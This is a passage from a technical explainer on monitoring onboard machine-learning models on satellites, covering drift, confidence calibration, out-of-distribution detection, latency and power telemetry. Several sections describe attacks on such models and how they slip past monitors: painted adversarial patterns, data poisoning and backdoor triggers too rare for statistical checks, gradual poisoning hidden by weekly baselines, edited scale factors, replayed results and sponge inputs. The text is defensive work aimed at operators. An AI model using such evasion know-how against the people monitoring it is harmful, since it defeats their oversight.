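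Even a statistically certain change could come from either the weather or the model. For simplicity, this example treats clear and partly cloudy images as one class. Suppose the filter recognises 95% of cloudy images and wrongly labels 2% of the others as cloudy. If 41% of images were truly cloudy, it would label 40% of all images as cloudy. That 40% could rise to 50%, with identical class counts, either because the true share rose to 52% or because the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 19% while the weather stayed the same.

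People can distinguish between these explanations by looking at a random sample of 50 rejected images. About one will not be cloudy if the season is cloudier, compared with about 11 if the filter has deteriorated. The satellite could send small, compressed versions, since a person can usually recognise cloud without the full image.

### When the filter discards the evidence

Such a sample exists only if the satellite keeps some of the images that its model rejects, as Φ-sat-1 did in its first weeks. *Orbit-AWARE* (Geng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a failing model can distort what reaches the ground. The model can give important images low scores, so that the satellite delays or deletes them, or give unimportant images high scores, so that they fill the radio link. To preserve evidence of such failures, the paper proposes that the satellite always store some images chosen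 regardless of the model's scores, and more of them when something looks wrong.

Geng and colleagues also separate three levels of concern. Distribution shift means only that the incoming data has changed. Reliability becomes questionable when the model's behaviour also becomes inconsistent. Operators need labels or other outside evidence to confirm that performance has declined. After an earthquake, for example, an onboard model that looks for damaged buildings should produce many more high scores than usual. A rule that automatically shut the model down in response would disable it when rescuers needed it.

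In a test on satellite images of disasters, with enough radio capacity for 10% of the data, the complete system delivered 14.3% more critical images than a simpler system that responds to drift with fixed rules. The two systems differ in several ways, so this figure does not isolate the benefit of the independent sample.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labelling even a small sample takes time, and some missions may never send the images to Earth. Vallez, Rodriguez-Bobada and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a distance between features could indicate a loss of accuracy without any labels. Several of them work for Ubotica, the company behind CogniSAT-6's processor. They had Earth observation in mind, but the images in *Measuring AI model performance and domain shift in unlabelled image data* are 35,129 photographs of human retinas. The team chose them as a substitute because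 they came from many cameras and included blurred and overexposed pictures.

The team divided the photographs into five parts and trained five networks to recognise an eye disease, testing each network on a different part. They blurred, brightened or sharpened the test photographs in steps. At each step they recorded the accuracy and the values of 512 artificial neurons near the network's output, then compared these values with those from the training images. The measure that worked best was the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

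JS(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q)

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

P and Q describe how often a neuron takes each value in the new images and in the training images. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, depends on which of the two comes first, while JS does not. (PSI avoids the same problem by adding the KL divergences in both directions.)

A correlation of −1 means that accuracy falls in a straight line as the divergence rises. The average correlations were −0.91 for blur, −0.87 for sharpness and −0.81 for brightness. They varied between the five networks, one of which had a brightness correlation of only −0.33. Each correlation is based on just five to ten steps of a single kind of distortion, but a camera in orbit may become dimmer and blurrier at the same time.

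Operators cannot work out how much accuracy they have lost from a strong correlation alone, and they would still need labelled images to decide which divergence should trigger an alarm. Vallez and colleagues add that their measure cannot detect a change in the classes themselves. If two classes exchanged their neuron values, the divergence could be zero while accuracy collapsed. They left tests on satellite images and on much smaller sets of new images for later work.

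### Gradual and sudden changes

In May 2025 the US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released *AI Data Security*, guidance for organisations that use AI. It includes a way to distinguish data drift from data poisoning. The agencies consider gradual changes more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic changes more likely to be an attempt to compromise the model, because attackers often want a large effect quickly (Australian Signals Directorate et al., 2025).

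The agencies present this as a likelihood, and satellites have obvious exceptions. If a camera shutter sticks halfway, part of every image is black from the next exposure on, and the mix of outputs can change within minutes. The cause is visible in the raw images, because the same pixels stay dark in every scene. The false alarms on Φsat-2 also appeared all at once, with no attacker involved. The agencies' list of causes of drift includes a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, which would be just as sudden.

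*Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* argues that slowly evolving attacks are attractive against spacecraft because updating or retraining a model takes operators so much effort. Suppose someone adds a little poisoned data before each weekly update, so that the share of images labelled cloudy rises by half a percentage point a week and the clear share falls by the same amount. If operators compare each week with the previous one, the stability index never exceeds 0.0002, but after 20 weeks the mix of labels has moved as far as in the cloud example above.

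Operators would need a fixed baseline to see the total change over the 20 weeks, because a baseline updated every week would hide a gradual change. The weather also changes over that time, so they should compare the results with the same weeks of an earlier year, if the mission is old enough. If a change is sudden, operators can look for its cause in the command log at that time, where they may find a new model version or camera setting.

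### Attack experiments and their effect on outputs

Researchers have demonstrated several attacks on models of this kind in simulation. In a study presented at a conference in 2022, Du and colleagues tested whether a large pattern painted on the ground could make a cloud detector classify clear land as cloudy. They digitally inserted versions of the pattern into 400 clear scenes that the detector had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to between 3% and 37%, depending on the version. A satellite that used this detector to filter out cloudy images would discard most of the affected scenes.

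The pattern had to cover about 4 square kilometres, and Du and colleagues never tested one outdoors. Groups of smaller patterns worked less well, leaving the detector's accuracy between 62% and 87%. A detector that used all 13 colour bands of the Sentinel-2 satellites instead of three stayed 96% accurate, although the team did not try every version of the pattern against it. In a real attack, one place would appear cloudy on every pass while weather satellites showed clear sky, but the worldwide mix of outputs would hardly change.

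*Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* reports two simulations from 2024 that used NASA's Core Flight System (cFS), a software framework that runs on many spacecraft, and OnAIR, a NASA platform for testing onboard AI. In the first, the researchers changed a training setting of a model that predicted changes in velocity during a rocket landing. They call this poisoning, although they left the training data unchanged. The model's mean squared error rose to between 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 8.8 × 10²⁵. Without the attack, the error was close to zero at a suitable setting but reached 3.46 × 10²⁴ at the highest setting they tried. The experiment therefore shows mainly that unsuitable settings ruin the training. A check for physically possible velocities would easily catch errors of this size.

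The second simulation used a model that detects craters in footage of NASA's Perseverance rover landing on Mars. After the researchers added noise to the images, the model stopped detecting the craters. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* shows example frames but gives no detection rate. An output of zero craters would be suspicious over rough ground but normal over a smooth plain, so operators would have to check the images. The noise in this test was visible, but the researchers note that subtler alterations could escape notice.

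### Poisoned data and backdoors

Data poisoning can leave a visible or an almost invisible trace, depending on its purpose. SPARTA's *Modify On-Board Values* (2022) lists label flipping and biased sampling, which shift the boundary between classes. If someone relabels thin cloud as clear in the training data, the model will accept more cloudy images everywhere, and its mix of outputs will change. SPARTA recommends regression tests, which here means running each new version on the same images and comparing its outputs with those of earlier versions. Because the images stay the same, weather cannot explain a difference. Legitimate retraining also changes some outputs, so the team has to examine the images on which the versions disagree.

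Suppose a backdoor's trigger appears in one of every 5,000 images and always changes the answer from clear to cloudy. The clear share then falls from 35% to 34.98%. In a sample of 5,000 independent images, chance alone typically moves that share by about 0.7 percentage points, over 30 times as much. The stability index would be about 0.0000002. A change this small would add 6 to χ² only after roughly 28 million independent images, or more than 75 years at 1,000 images a day.

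Separate baselines for each location make detection more likely. For example, the trigger might always be at one site, where 40% of images are normally cloudy. The probability that the satellite would label 20 independent images of that site in a row as cloudy by chance is about 1 in 90 million. Such a run would be remarkable even among 10,000 monitored sites. But if the attacker uses the trigger only once, it produces a single surprising classification, which is hard to distinguish from the filter's ordinary daily mistakes.

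Testers can also search the model itself for a trigger before uploading it. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that the European Space Agency (ESA) held on this problem in 2025. The competition's 45 models forecast spacecraft telemetry instead of classifying images. The organisers had hidden a different trigger in each by retraining a clean model, which required poisoning only one thirtieth of the original data. When a trigger appeared in the telemetry, the model repeated the trigger's shape in its forecast. Without the trigger, the poisoned models behaved almost exactly like the clean one, so monitoring their accuracy would not have exposed them.

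The 217 teams had to reconstruct the triggers, and the organisers scored the average error relative to each trigger's range of values. An answer with every value set to zero scored 0.173. Half the teams did better, and the winner reached 0.044. A search can therefore recover many triggers quite accurately, but the teams knew how long the triggers were and how the models would react, and they had the clean model for comparison. Someone checking a real update might have none of this help.

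A pattern that provokes a strong reaction from a model does not prove an attack. Kotowski and colleagues note that harmless drift, a new sequence of commands or a particular manoeuvre can make a model look poisoned. The competition's original proposal, *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025), also lists a change of mission phase. Kotowski and colleagues wanted teams to reconstruct the full shape of each trigger so that spacecraft engineers could examine it. An engineer might recognise the pattern as telemetry from a routine manoeuvre that the model had learned from genuine data.

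## Abnormal patterns of confidence

Most classifiers output a confidence along with each class. Operators can monitor both the confidence and the mix of classes, since confidence can reveal changes that don't affect the mix. For example, a filter might still label 40% of images as cloudy while its average confidence jumps from 0.73 to 0.99. To interpret such a jump, operators need to know how the software calculates confidence.

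### From raw scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class. The softmax function converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the raw score of class i. The classifier chooses the class with the highest score, and the confidence is the value of p for that class. Suppose a cloud filter gives an image the scores 2.0 for cloudy, 0.5 for partly cloudy and 0.1 for clear. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1.11, which add up to about 10.1, so the confidence in "cloudy" is 7.39 / 10.1 = 0.73.

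The formula for confidence does not include how often the classifier is right, so confidence may not match the probability of a correct answer, and training can widen the gap. The training algorithm usually minimises −ln p, where p is the softmax value of the correct class. For an image that the network already classifies correctly, the algorithm can reduce this loss further by increasing the differences between the class scores. Raising p from 0.73 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.32 to 0.01 without changing the class. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) links this effect to overconfidence in large networks. On a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average confidence of a 110-layer network was well above its accuracy, while that of a five-layer network of an older design was close to its accuracy.

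Softmax outputs also cannot indicate that an input belongs to none of the classes. If the camera shutter stays closed, the cloud filter still assigns its three classes probabilities that sum to 1.

### Calibration and why it needs labels

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80 of every 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. To measure the mismatch, Guo and colleagues use the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort n answers into bins by confidence and compare the accuracy in each bin with its average confidence:

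ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

|Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc(Bₘ) the share of them that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) their average confidence. Suppose the filter classifies 100 images with a confidence of 0.73 each and gets 73 right. The error is zero. If the confidence rises to 0.99 and the same 73 answers are right, the error is 0.26.

A satellite can calculate conf(Bₘ) from its own outputs, but calculating acc(Bₘ) requires the correct classes, which the satellite does not have. People on the ground therefore have to label a sample of images, including some that the filter rejected. The sample has to be fairly large because, with 50 images in a bin and a true accuracy of 90%, chance typically moves the measured accuracy by about four percentage points, enough to hide a mismatch of five.

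### A wrong scale factor

If a wrong scale factor triples the filter's scores to 6.0, 1.5 and 0.3, the confidence in "cloudy" rises from 0.73 to 0.99. The class stays the same because multiplying all the scores by one positive number does not change their order. Engineers use the same property to correct overconfident models through temperature scaling, in which they multiply the scores by a factor β chosen using labelled images. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the scores that never changes the chosen class.

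A faulty conversion to low-precision numbers could triple the scores. Many accelerators calculate with 8-bit integers, so conversion software represents each score as

z ≈ s(q − q₀)

where q is a whole number from −128 to 127, s a scale factor and q₀ an offset. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, warns that some models converted with the software LiteRT output q itself, and that a program which ignores s and q₀ receives the wrong numbers. If the outputs are raw scores, the missing offset has no effect, since softmax ignores a constant added to every score. The missing scale factor makes every score 1/s times as large. With s = 1/3 the scores triple, and with s = 0.1 the confidence in the example reaches 0.9999997.

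A scale error inside the network does more damage than one at the output. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran an 8-bit image classifier on a Qualcomm accelerator that ignored the supplied scale factors without reporting an error. Accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%, although the same model file worked normally on an ordinary processor.

An unannounced model could have the same effect as a faulty conversion. Suppose the approved release produces the scores 6.0, 1.5 and 0.3 for an image and divides them by 3 to correct its overconfidence. A release without this correction would report a confidence of 0.99 for the same image. Someone could also change the divisor on purpose, for instance to push doubtful answers above the threshold at which the spacecraft acts on them.

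Operators can test for a common factor with a stored reference image, because softmax values preserve the differences between scores:

ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ

In the example, the difference between cloudy and partly cloudy grows from 1.5 to 4.5, and that between partly cloudy and clear grows from 0.4 to 1.2. Both triple, which suggests a single factor. The satellite must send enough decimal places for this test, because at two decimals the value for "clear" would arrive as 0.00.

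The test identifies the factor but not its origin, so operators have to combine it with file records:

| Cause | File hash | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty conversion | Matches the approved file, which contains the fault | The jump follows a planned update, and a replica of the flight hardware reproduces it |
| Unannounced model | Matches a different release | The registry explains the missing correction |
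| Tampering | Matches no release, or looks normal if someone changed only the working copy | The log contains no update at the time of the jump |

Tests before upload can miss such a fault if they compare only accuracy. Rane found that an 8-bit version of the image network ResNet 50 lost just 0.15 percentage points of accuracy but changed its answer on 4.07% of the test images. It corrected 102 mistakes and made 114 new ones. For a better test, Rane chose the 200 images on which the original model's top two classes had the closest scores. Each of the 40 image-model conversions that changed at least 0.5% of answers on the full test set also changed at least one answer on these 200. However, scaling all the scores by the same factor changes no answers, so operators should compare scores as well as classes on such images.

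### Five patterns and how to check them

Confidence can depart from its baseline in several recognisable ways, and each has innocent and hostile explanations:

| Pattern | Harmless cause | Fault | Attack | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General fall | A new season or region | A blurred lens or wrong brightness scaling | Poisoned training data that blurs the line between classes | Process a stored reference image |
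| General rise | Easier scenes, or a model that engineers trained for longer | A wrong scale factor | An edited scale factor | Compare score differences and file hashes |
| Scores stuck at one value | Darkness in every image, or coarse rounding | A frozen camera image or output | Replay of old results | Process reference images that operators choose at random |
| Two clusters | Two kinds of scene | Two model versions, or one bad camera of two | Alteration of some of the images | Sort by scene, camera and version |
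| High confidence in one class under narrow conditions | A distinctive place, such as a salt flat | Glare at one angle of the sun | A backdoor trigger or a painted pattern | Cover parts of the image and run the model again |

After a general fall in confidence, operators can use a reference image to distinguish problems with the input from problems with the model, because the image does not pass through the camera. If the model's confidence on the reference image is normal, they should examine new images for blur or unfamiliar scenery. If it has fallen too, they should check the model and its settings. If the fall began with a new model version, they should also review that version's training data. In *ML-EXray* (2021), a preprocessing mistake that put the colour channels in the wrong order reduced the accuracy of image classifiers by 7% to 19%. A reference image reveals such a mistake only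 if the satellite stores the image in raw form and preprocesses it again for each test.

Stuck scores can come from the number format alone. If software stores confidence in 8 bits as multiples of 1/256, the highest possible value is 255/256, or about 0.996. A filter that assigns very high confidence to most images will report exactly that number repeatedly. To check for a replay, operators can choose two reference images at random during a contact window and have the filter score them. An earlier recording is unlikely to contain the right pair of scores.

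An average confidence can hide two clusters of values. If half the images have a confidence of 0.48 and the other half 0.98, the average is 0.73. Operators can see the split if the satellite sends a histogram, which takes 20 bytes for ten bins with two-byte counts. The split is harmless if one cluster contains day images and the other night images, and each is similar to the baseline for its time of day. If the clusters correspond to different model versions, the split suggests an incomplete rollout or an unannounced model.

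High confidence under narrow conditions is harder to explain, because a backdoor needs to affect only a few images. Suppose the filter is 99% confident that a desert site is cloudy, but the answer changes to "clear" when engineers cover one small patch of the image. The answer depended on that patch, which could contain a backdoor trigger or just a spot of glare. If the patch stays in the same position in the camera frame as the satellite moves, the cause is probably in the optics. If it stays at the same place on the ground, engineers should find out what is there and test the images on an older version of the model with different training data.

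### Detecting unfamiliar images

A general fall in confidence often means that the satellite is imaging something new. Out-of-distribution detectors are designed to identify this in each image, but they differ in what they measure.

The simplest detector flags every image whose top confidence is below a threshold. An energy score uses the raw scores instead:

E = −ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Unfamiliar images often produce low raw scores and therefore high energy. Scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1 give a confidence of 0.73 and an energy of −2.3. Adding 10 to each score leaves the confidence unchanged but lowers the energy to −12.3, so the energy retains information that softmax removes. A wrong scale factor can mislead both detectors. For example, tripling the original scores raises the confidence and lowers the energy to −6.0, which makes the image look more familiar.

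An ensemble consists of several models that engineers have trained separately for the same task. The models tend to agree on familiar images and disagree on strange ones. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single model: software runs it many times on the same image and switches off a random selection of its artificial neurons each time. *Glass Box at Orbit* (2026), a proposal for small satellites, uses 20 such runs and calculates the entropy of the averaged result:

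H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely. A wrong scale factor that triples the scores in the example lowers the entropy from 0.77 to 0.08, so the proposal's claim that damaged weights raise entropy even when the top class looks certain cannot hold for all damage. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) cautions that dropout often underestimates how uncertain a model should be about unfamiliar data.

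Other detectors measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the list of features, μ is their average over the training images, and Σ is a table of how they vary together. Distance counts for less in directions where the training images vary a lot.

The costs differ greatly. For a 5-megabyte model and four bytes per stored number, they are roughly:

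| Detector | Extra memory | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| Top-score threshold | Almost none | Almost none |
| Energy score | Almost none | One exponential per class |
| Ensemble of five models | 20 megabytes | Four more inferences |
| Dropout with 20 runs | Almost none | Up to 19 more inferences |
| Feature distance, 16 features | About 1 kilobyte | A few hundred multiplications |
| Feature distance, 2,048 features | About 17 megabytes | About 4 million multiplications |

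The marine model on Φsat-2 has 16 features, while ResNet 50 produces 2,048. A feature distance therefore takes little computation only if the network reduces each image to a small number of features.

### How well the detectors work

*Data Lifecycle Management in Evolving Input Distributions for Learning-based Aerospace Applications* (Banerjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), an early aerospace study, used a detector to help choose which images people should label. The model being monitored was trained to estimate a satellite's position and orientation from simulated images. All 300 training images showed the satellite against empty space. The test images added the Earth in the background, lens flares and a growing number of damaged pixels. For each image, the detector estimated how much the model's prediction depended on weights that the training data had left uncertain. An algorithm then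 selected a varied set of images with uncertain predictions for labelling and retraining.

The retrained model performed about as well as one given labels for every image, but needed only about half as many labels. However, it received labels immediately, whereas a satellite would have to wait for contact windows and human experts. Banerjee and colleagues measured how much labelling the model needed and how well it performed, so their results do not show how many unfamiliar images the detector missed.

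In recent tests by Almansour and Tonguz, detectors could catch 95% of unfamiliar images only by flagging most familiar ones too. The share of familiar images flagged at that setting is called FPR95. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) instead uses the term for the share of unfamiliar images that pass as familiar when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones, so FPR95 figures from different papers may not be comparable.

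Newer methods add a classifier for detection. In *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, Ekim, Tadesse and Robinson (2024) compare a network's internal values on familiar and newly collected satellite images to assign provisional labels, "familiar" or "unfamiliar". They then train a small classifier on these labels. In 13 of 17 test setups, the provisional labels worked nearly as well as the best possible labels. The method needs a collection of new images first, so it suits a mission that has already been flying for a while.

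A model can classify an unfamiliar image correctly. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) reports a test with radar images in which the detector flagged most of one set as unfamiliar, although the classifier remained accurate. In another set, the detector flagged fewer images but the classifier was less accurate. If operators discarded every flagged image, they could lose many good results and keep bad ones.

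### Confident mistakes and the value of a trend

The main objection to monitoring confidence is that a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. On an unfamiliar image, one raw score may happen to be much higher than the rest, and softmax then produces a high confidence. An attacker can also design an adversarial example to produce high confidence, so that the image is misclassified and still passes a confidence threshold.

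*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) uses a network that locates 11 known points on a spacecraft and gives each a confidence p. The method draws a disk of radius τ/p around each estimated location, with τ chosen on labelled simulated images so that all the true points would lie inside their disks in 90% of cases. It then collects every pose that fits all the disks. A scale fault that raised p from 0.73 to 0.99 would shrink a disk's radius by about a quarter without making the network more accurate.

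The 90% guarantee holds only if new images resemble those used to choose τ. On photographs of a model spacecraft in a laboratory, the set contained the true pose for 80.4% of images in diffuse light and 66.0% under a harsh lamp. In some failures no pose fitted all the disks, which would warn operators. But in 8.0% of the diffuse images and 18.1% of the harshly lit ones, the method gave a plausible set that excluded the true pose. When Chenni and colleagues aimed for only 70% coverage, these silent failures rose to 43.5% of the diffuse images.

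Making the simulated images look like the laboratory photographs before choosing τ reduced silent failures to at most 3.3%, but it also made the disks much larger. In two example images at the 90% setting, the typical radius grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. The adjustment also required unlabelled photographs from the same laboratory setting as the test images, and a mission may not have comparable images before it reaches its target.

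Coverage was even lower in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, where Dolgov (2026) tested a simpler network on the same photographs. The network's ranges for orientation should have contained the true value in 90% of cases, but they did so in 21% to 38% of cases in diffuse light and 9% to 15% under the harsh lamp. Dolgov presents the network as a diagnostic baseline that is too inaccurate to use in flight. Its ranges have the same width for every image, so they could not have shown which estimates were bad. Comparing the estimated pose with a measurement from another sensor would give an independent check.

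Supporters of confidence monitoring can reply that operators can track trends in confidence scores without calibrating them. Even if a score of 0.85 does not mean an 85% chance of being correct, operators can record that a region usually averages 0.85 and investigate when the average changes. *Event-RGB Fusion for Spacecraft Pose Estimation Under Harsh Lighting* (2025) supports this use. Its method combines an ordinary camera with one that records changes in brightness, and the method's uncertainty rose in harsh light and correlated with its error. This held even in a sequence where the pose estimates were poor, so the uncertainty could still have warned operators of difficult conditions.

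Averaging confidence over many images can reveal broad changes but not isolated attacks. Suppose the confidence of single images varies around 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The average of 40 independent images then has a standard deviation of about 0.024, so a fall to 0.75 would stand out. But one adversarial image with a confidence of 0.99 among 1,000 images would raise the average by only 0.00014.

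Planned updates also change the baseline for confidence. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) found that reducing the numerical precision of vision-language models improved the calibration of some and worsened that of others. Operators can measure this effect before activating an update if their regression tests also compare the confidence of the old and new versions. If they adjust the baseline by the difference, they can still recognise a change in the camera or the scenery during the new version's first weeks.

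## Changes in inference time, power and temperature

An onboard model can slow down even when its answers and confidence are normal. Inference latency is the time between requesting an inference and receiving its result. Satellites can measure it without labels or stored images, and each measurement takes only a few bytes of telemetry. However, a hot processor, a larger image, another program running at the same time or an attack can all increase latency, so operators usually need power and temperature readings as well.

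### What inference latency includes

Latency is the sum of several stages:

t = t_wait + t_transfer + t_pre + t_compute

An image first waits until the processor is free. The computer then moves the image to where the model runs, preprocesses it and carries out the model's calculations. Suppose these stages take 5, 10, 5 and 40 milliseconds, or 60 in total. If a slow connection doubles the transfer time, the total rises to 70 milliseconds even though nothing is wrong with the model. Operators can locate the delay only if the satellite times each stage.

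Transferring data can take far longer than running the model. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) describes a system that records a microcontroller's power use during an inference and checks the recording for signs of an altered input. The inference took 0.96 milliseconds and the check took 1.65. Paul and Zuzak calculated that sending the 10-kilobyte recording to a second chip would add 10 milliseconds over the fastest connection they considered and 868 over the slowest.

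Timing errors can mislead operators. Programs often send a job to an accelerator and continue without waiting for the result, so a timer that stops when the job is sent misses most of the computation. A timer based on the spacecraft's adjustable clock can also record a very long or even negative latency if ground controllers correct the clock during an inference.

### The median and the slowest one per cent

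A higher median inference time suggests a cause that affects most inferences, while a higher 99th percentile alone suggests an occasional one. For example, if 980 of a day's 1,000 inferences take 60 milliseconds and another program slows the other 20 so that each takes 300 milliseconds, the median is still 60 and the average rises only to 64.8. The 99th percentile, where the slowest one per cent begins, rises to 300. If a slower clock instead lengthens every inference to 72 milliseconds, the median and the 99th percentile both rise to 72.

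Only ten of 1,000 inferences fall in the slowest one per cent, so a single unusual pass can change the 99th-percentile inference time. Operators still need to watch that figure on missions with a deadline. CogniSAT-6 has 60 to 90 seconds to analyse a picture and turn, so one late result could make the satellite miss its target even if the median were normal.

### When the image affects the time

Most image classifiers perform the same operations on every image of a given size, so their latency hardly depends on the content. *TinyML-Driven Cybersecurity for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Le, Tran and Le, 2026) compares simple models for detecting attacks on a spacecraft's radio link. Logistic regression calculates one weighted sum, which takes exactly one multiplication per input value. A random forest follows a path through each of many decision trees, so its inference time depends on the length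 of those paths.

Inference time also varies in neural networks with early exits, which stop at an intermediate layer if its answer is confident enough. An image of clear desert might take 15 milliseconds, while one of thin cloud over snow might take 40. A scale fault that inflates confidence would make inference faster, so operators should investigate unexpected drops in latency as well as increases.

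Object detectors take longer when they find more objects, so an image of a crowded harbour can take longer to process than one of open sea. Detectors typically propose many overlapping boxes and compare them in pairs to remove duplicates. Comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000.

The same applies to a chain of models. On Φsat-2, only tiles with enough sea reach the main network. An image of 4,096 × 4,096 pixels has 16,384 tiles, so the network might run 1,638 times on a coastal image with 10% sea and ten times as often on a mid-ocean image. A baseline for the time per processed tile would remove most of the resulting difference in inference time.

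Even a fixed network's energy use can vary slightly between inputs on accelerators that skip multiplications by zero. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) lists the numbers of arithmetic operations and memory accesses as the two main influences on the energy of an inference. An image that produces many zeros inside the network reduces both on these accelerators.

### Ordinary causes of a slowdown

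| Cause | How it slows inference | Typical trace |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | After a restart, the computer has to load the model and reserve memory | Only the first few inferences are slow |
| Heat | The processor lowers its clock to avoid overheating | All inferences slow down above a certain temperature, often at the same point in each orbit |
| Power-saving mode | A limit on power forces a lower clock | A sudden change after a command or a low battery reading |
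| Shared computing | Another program uses the processor or memory | Longer waits that match the other program's schedule |
| Memory filling up | Programs keep data they no longer need, and the computer spends time making room | A slowdown that grows over hours and ends with a restart |
| Larger images | The model has more pixels to process | Four times the computation if width and height double |

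Memory errors can also lengthen single inferences, if the computer has to repeat an operation.

### A slowed clock or an extra process

A processor works in steps called cycles, and its clock frequency is the number of cycles per second. If an inference needs N cycles at frequency f, it takes

t = N / f

An inference that takes 40 milliseconds at 1,300 megahertz uses 52 million cycles. If the clock slows to 1,000 megahertz, those cycles take 52 milliseconds. This holds for a compute-bound inference, in which the processor calculates the whole time. If the processor spent 10 of the original 40 milliseconds waiting for memory, and the memory kept its normal speed, the slowed inference would take only 49 milliseconds.

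An extra process that used the processor for 12 milliseconds during each inference would also lengthen it to 52. Power readings can separate the two cases, because a processor's power depends on its clock:

P ≈ P_idle + kV²f

Here P_idle is the power that the processor draws when it has nothing to calculate, V is its voltage, and k depends on the chip and the type of calculation. Suppose the idle power is 2 watts, calculation adds 8 watts at 1,300 megahertz, and the satellite starts one inference every 100 milliseconds:

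| Situation | Inference time | Power during inference | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40 ms | 10.0 W | 5.2 W |
| Slower clock, same voltage | 52 ms | 8.2 W | 5.2 W |
| Slower clock, voltage 10% lower | 52 ms | 7.0 W | 4.6 W |
| Extra process | 52 ms | 10.0 W | 6.2 W |

The slower clock spreads the same work over a longer time, so power falls during the inference and average power stays the same or falls. The extra process adds work, so average power rises. If that process ran on another core, power during the inference would exceed 10 watts. If a satellite reports only average power, the extra process could show up in the data, but a slower clock at the same voltage would look normal.

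A cycle counter is a second way to tell the slower clock from the extra process. The processor still completes 52 million cycles per inference with the slower clock, but it completes 67.6 million with the extra process because it then runs at full speed for 52 milliseconds.

Real power readings are harder to interpret because chips draw more power when they are hot, and a sensor on the main supply also measures radios and heaters. The two causes can also occur together, since a hidden process may heat the processor until it lowers its clock speed. Operators who find a slowed clock should therefore also check why the processor is hot. They can pause the model during a contact window and measure the idle power. If it is well above 2 watts, something else is probably running, although this test would miss a process that stops when the model does.

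### Inputs and models that cost more energy

A sponge example is an input designed to make a model use more time or energy. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises their central observation that inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of time and energy. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), sponge examples increased the time and energy used by language models about 30-fold. One input increased a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

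An attacker can add much less computation to an image classifier than to a language model, because a language model can generate a longer answer, while a classifier performs a fixed list of operations. The attacker can mainly choose inputs that produce fewer zeros, so that an accelerator that skips multiplications by zero has fewer to skip. If the accelerator normally skips 60% of the multiplications, the worst possible input makes it perform all of them, which is 2.5 times the usual number. On a chip that skips nothing, the input doesn't affect the number of multiplications.

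Isolated sponge examples would raise the slowest one per cent of inference times but not the median. A few images of crowded harbours would have a similar effect on an object detector. If operators have the image, they can inspect it and rerun it on a replica of the flight computer. *The State of AI Ethics Report* also describes limiting the energy of each inference as a safeguard. This would protect a satellite's battery, but an attacker could then use images that exceed the limit to prevent the model from answering.

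Sponge poisoning changes the model instead, so that every input takes more time and energy to process. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, found that it could cancel nearly all the savings from an accelerator, even if the attacker controlled only a few of the training updates. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) reports an unnoticeable loss of accuracy, so a poisoned model would pass a test that measures only accuracy. A comparison of old and new versions on flight-like hardware should therefore include time and energy. An increase in either does not prove poisoning, since engineers may have chosen a larger network for better accuracy. Cinà and colleagues also examined ways to repair a poisoned model and concluded that these may be too demanding for most users.

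### Hidden processes and substituted models

Processors contain hardware performance counters, which count events such as cache misses (requests for data that is not in the processor's fast memory). *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection* reported that these counts could identify malicious programs on Android and Linux devices, including new variants of families the researchers had already examined. Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018) questioned the approach in *Hardware performance counters can detect malware: Myth or fact?*. Spacecraft operators, unlike phone users, can list every program that should be running and when, so an unexplained load stands out even if its counts resemble no known malware.

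A substituted model changes the latency if its size or structure is different. If only the weights differ, the model performs the same number of operations, so the latency should barely change. *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) detected changed weights from tiny variations in power instead. The method measures the voltage across a resistor in a microcontroller's power supply and compares the pattern with a recording from the unaltered model. Noise made single recordings from a normal and a poisoned model look identical, but a statistical test on filtered recordings of five inferences distinguished them. In 1,600 test cases with four small models, the method detected every alteration and raised no false alarms.

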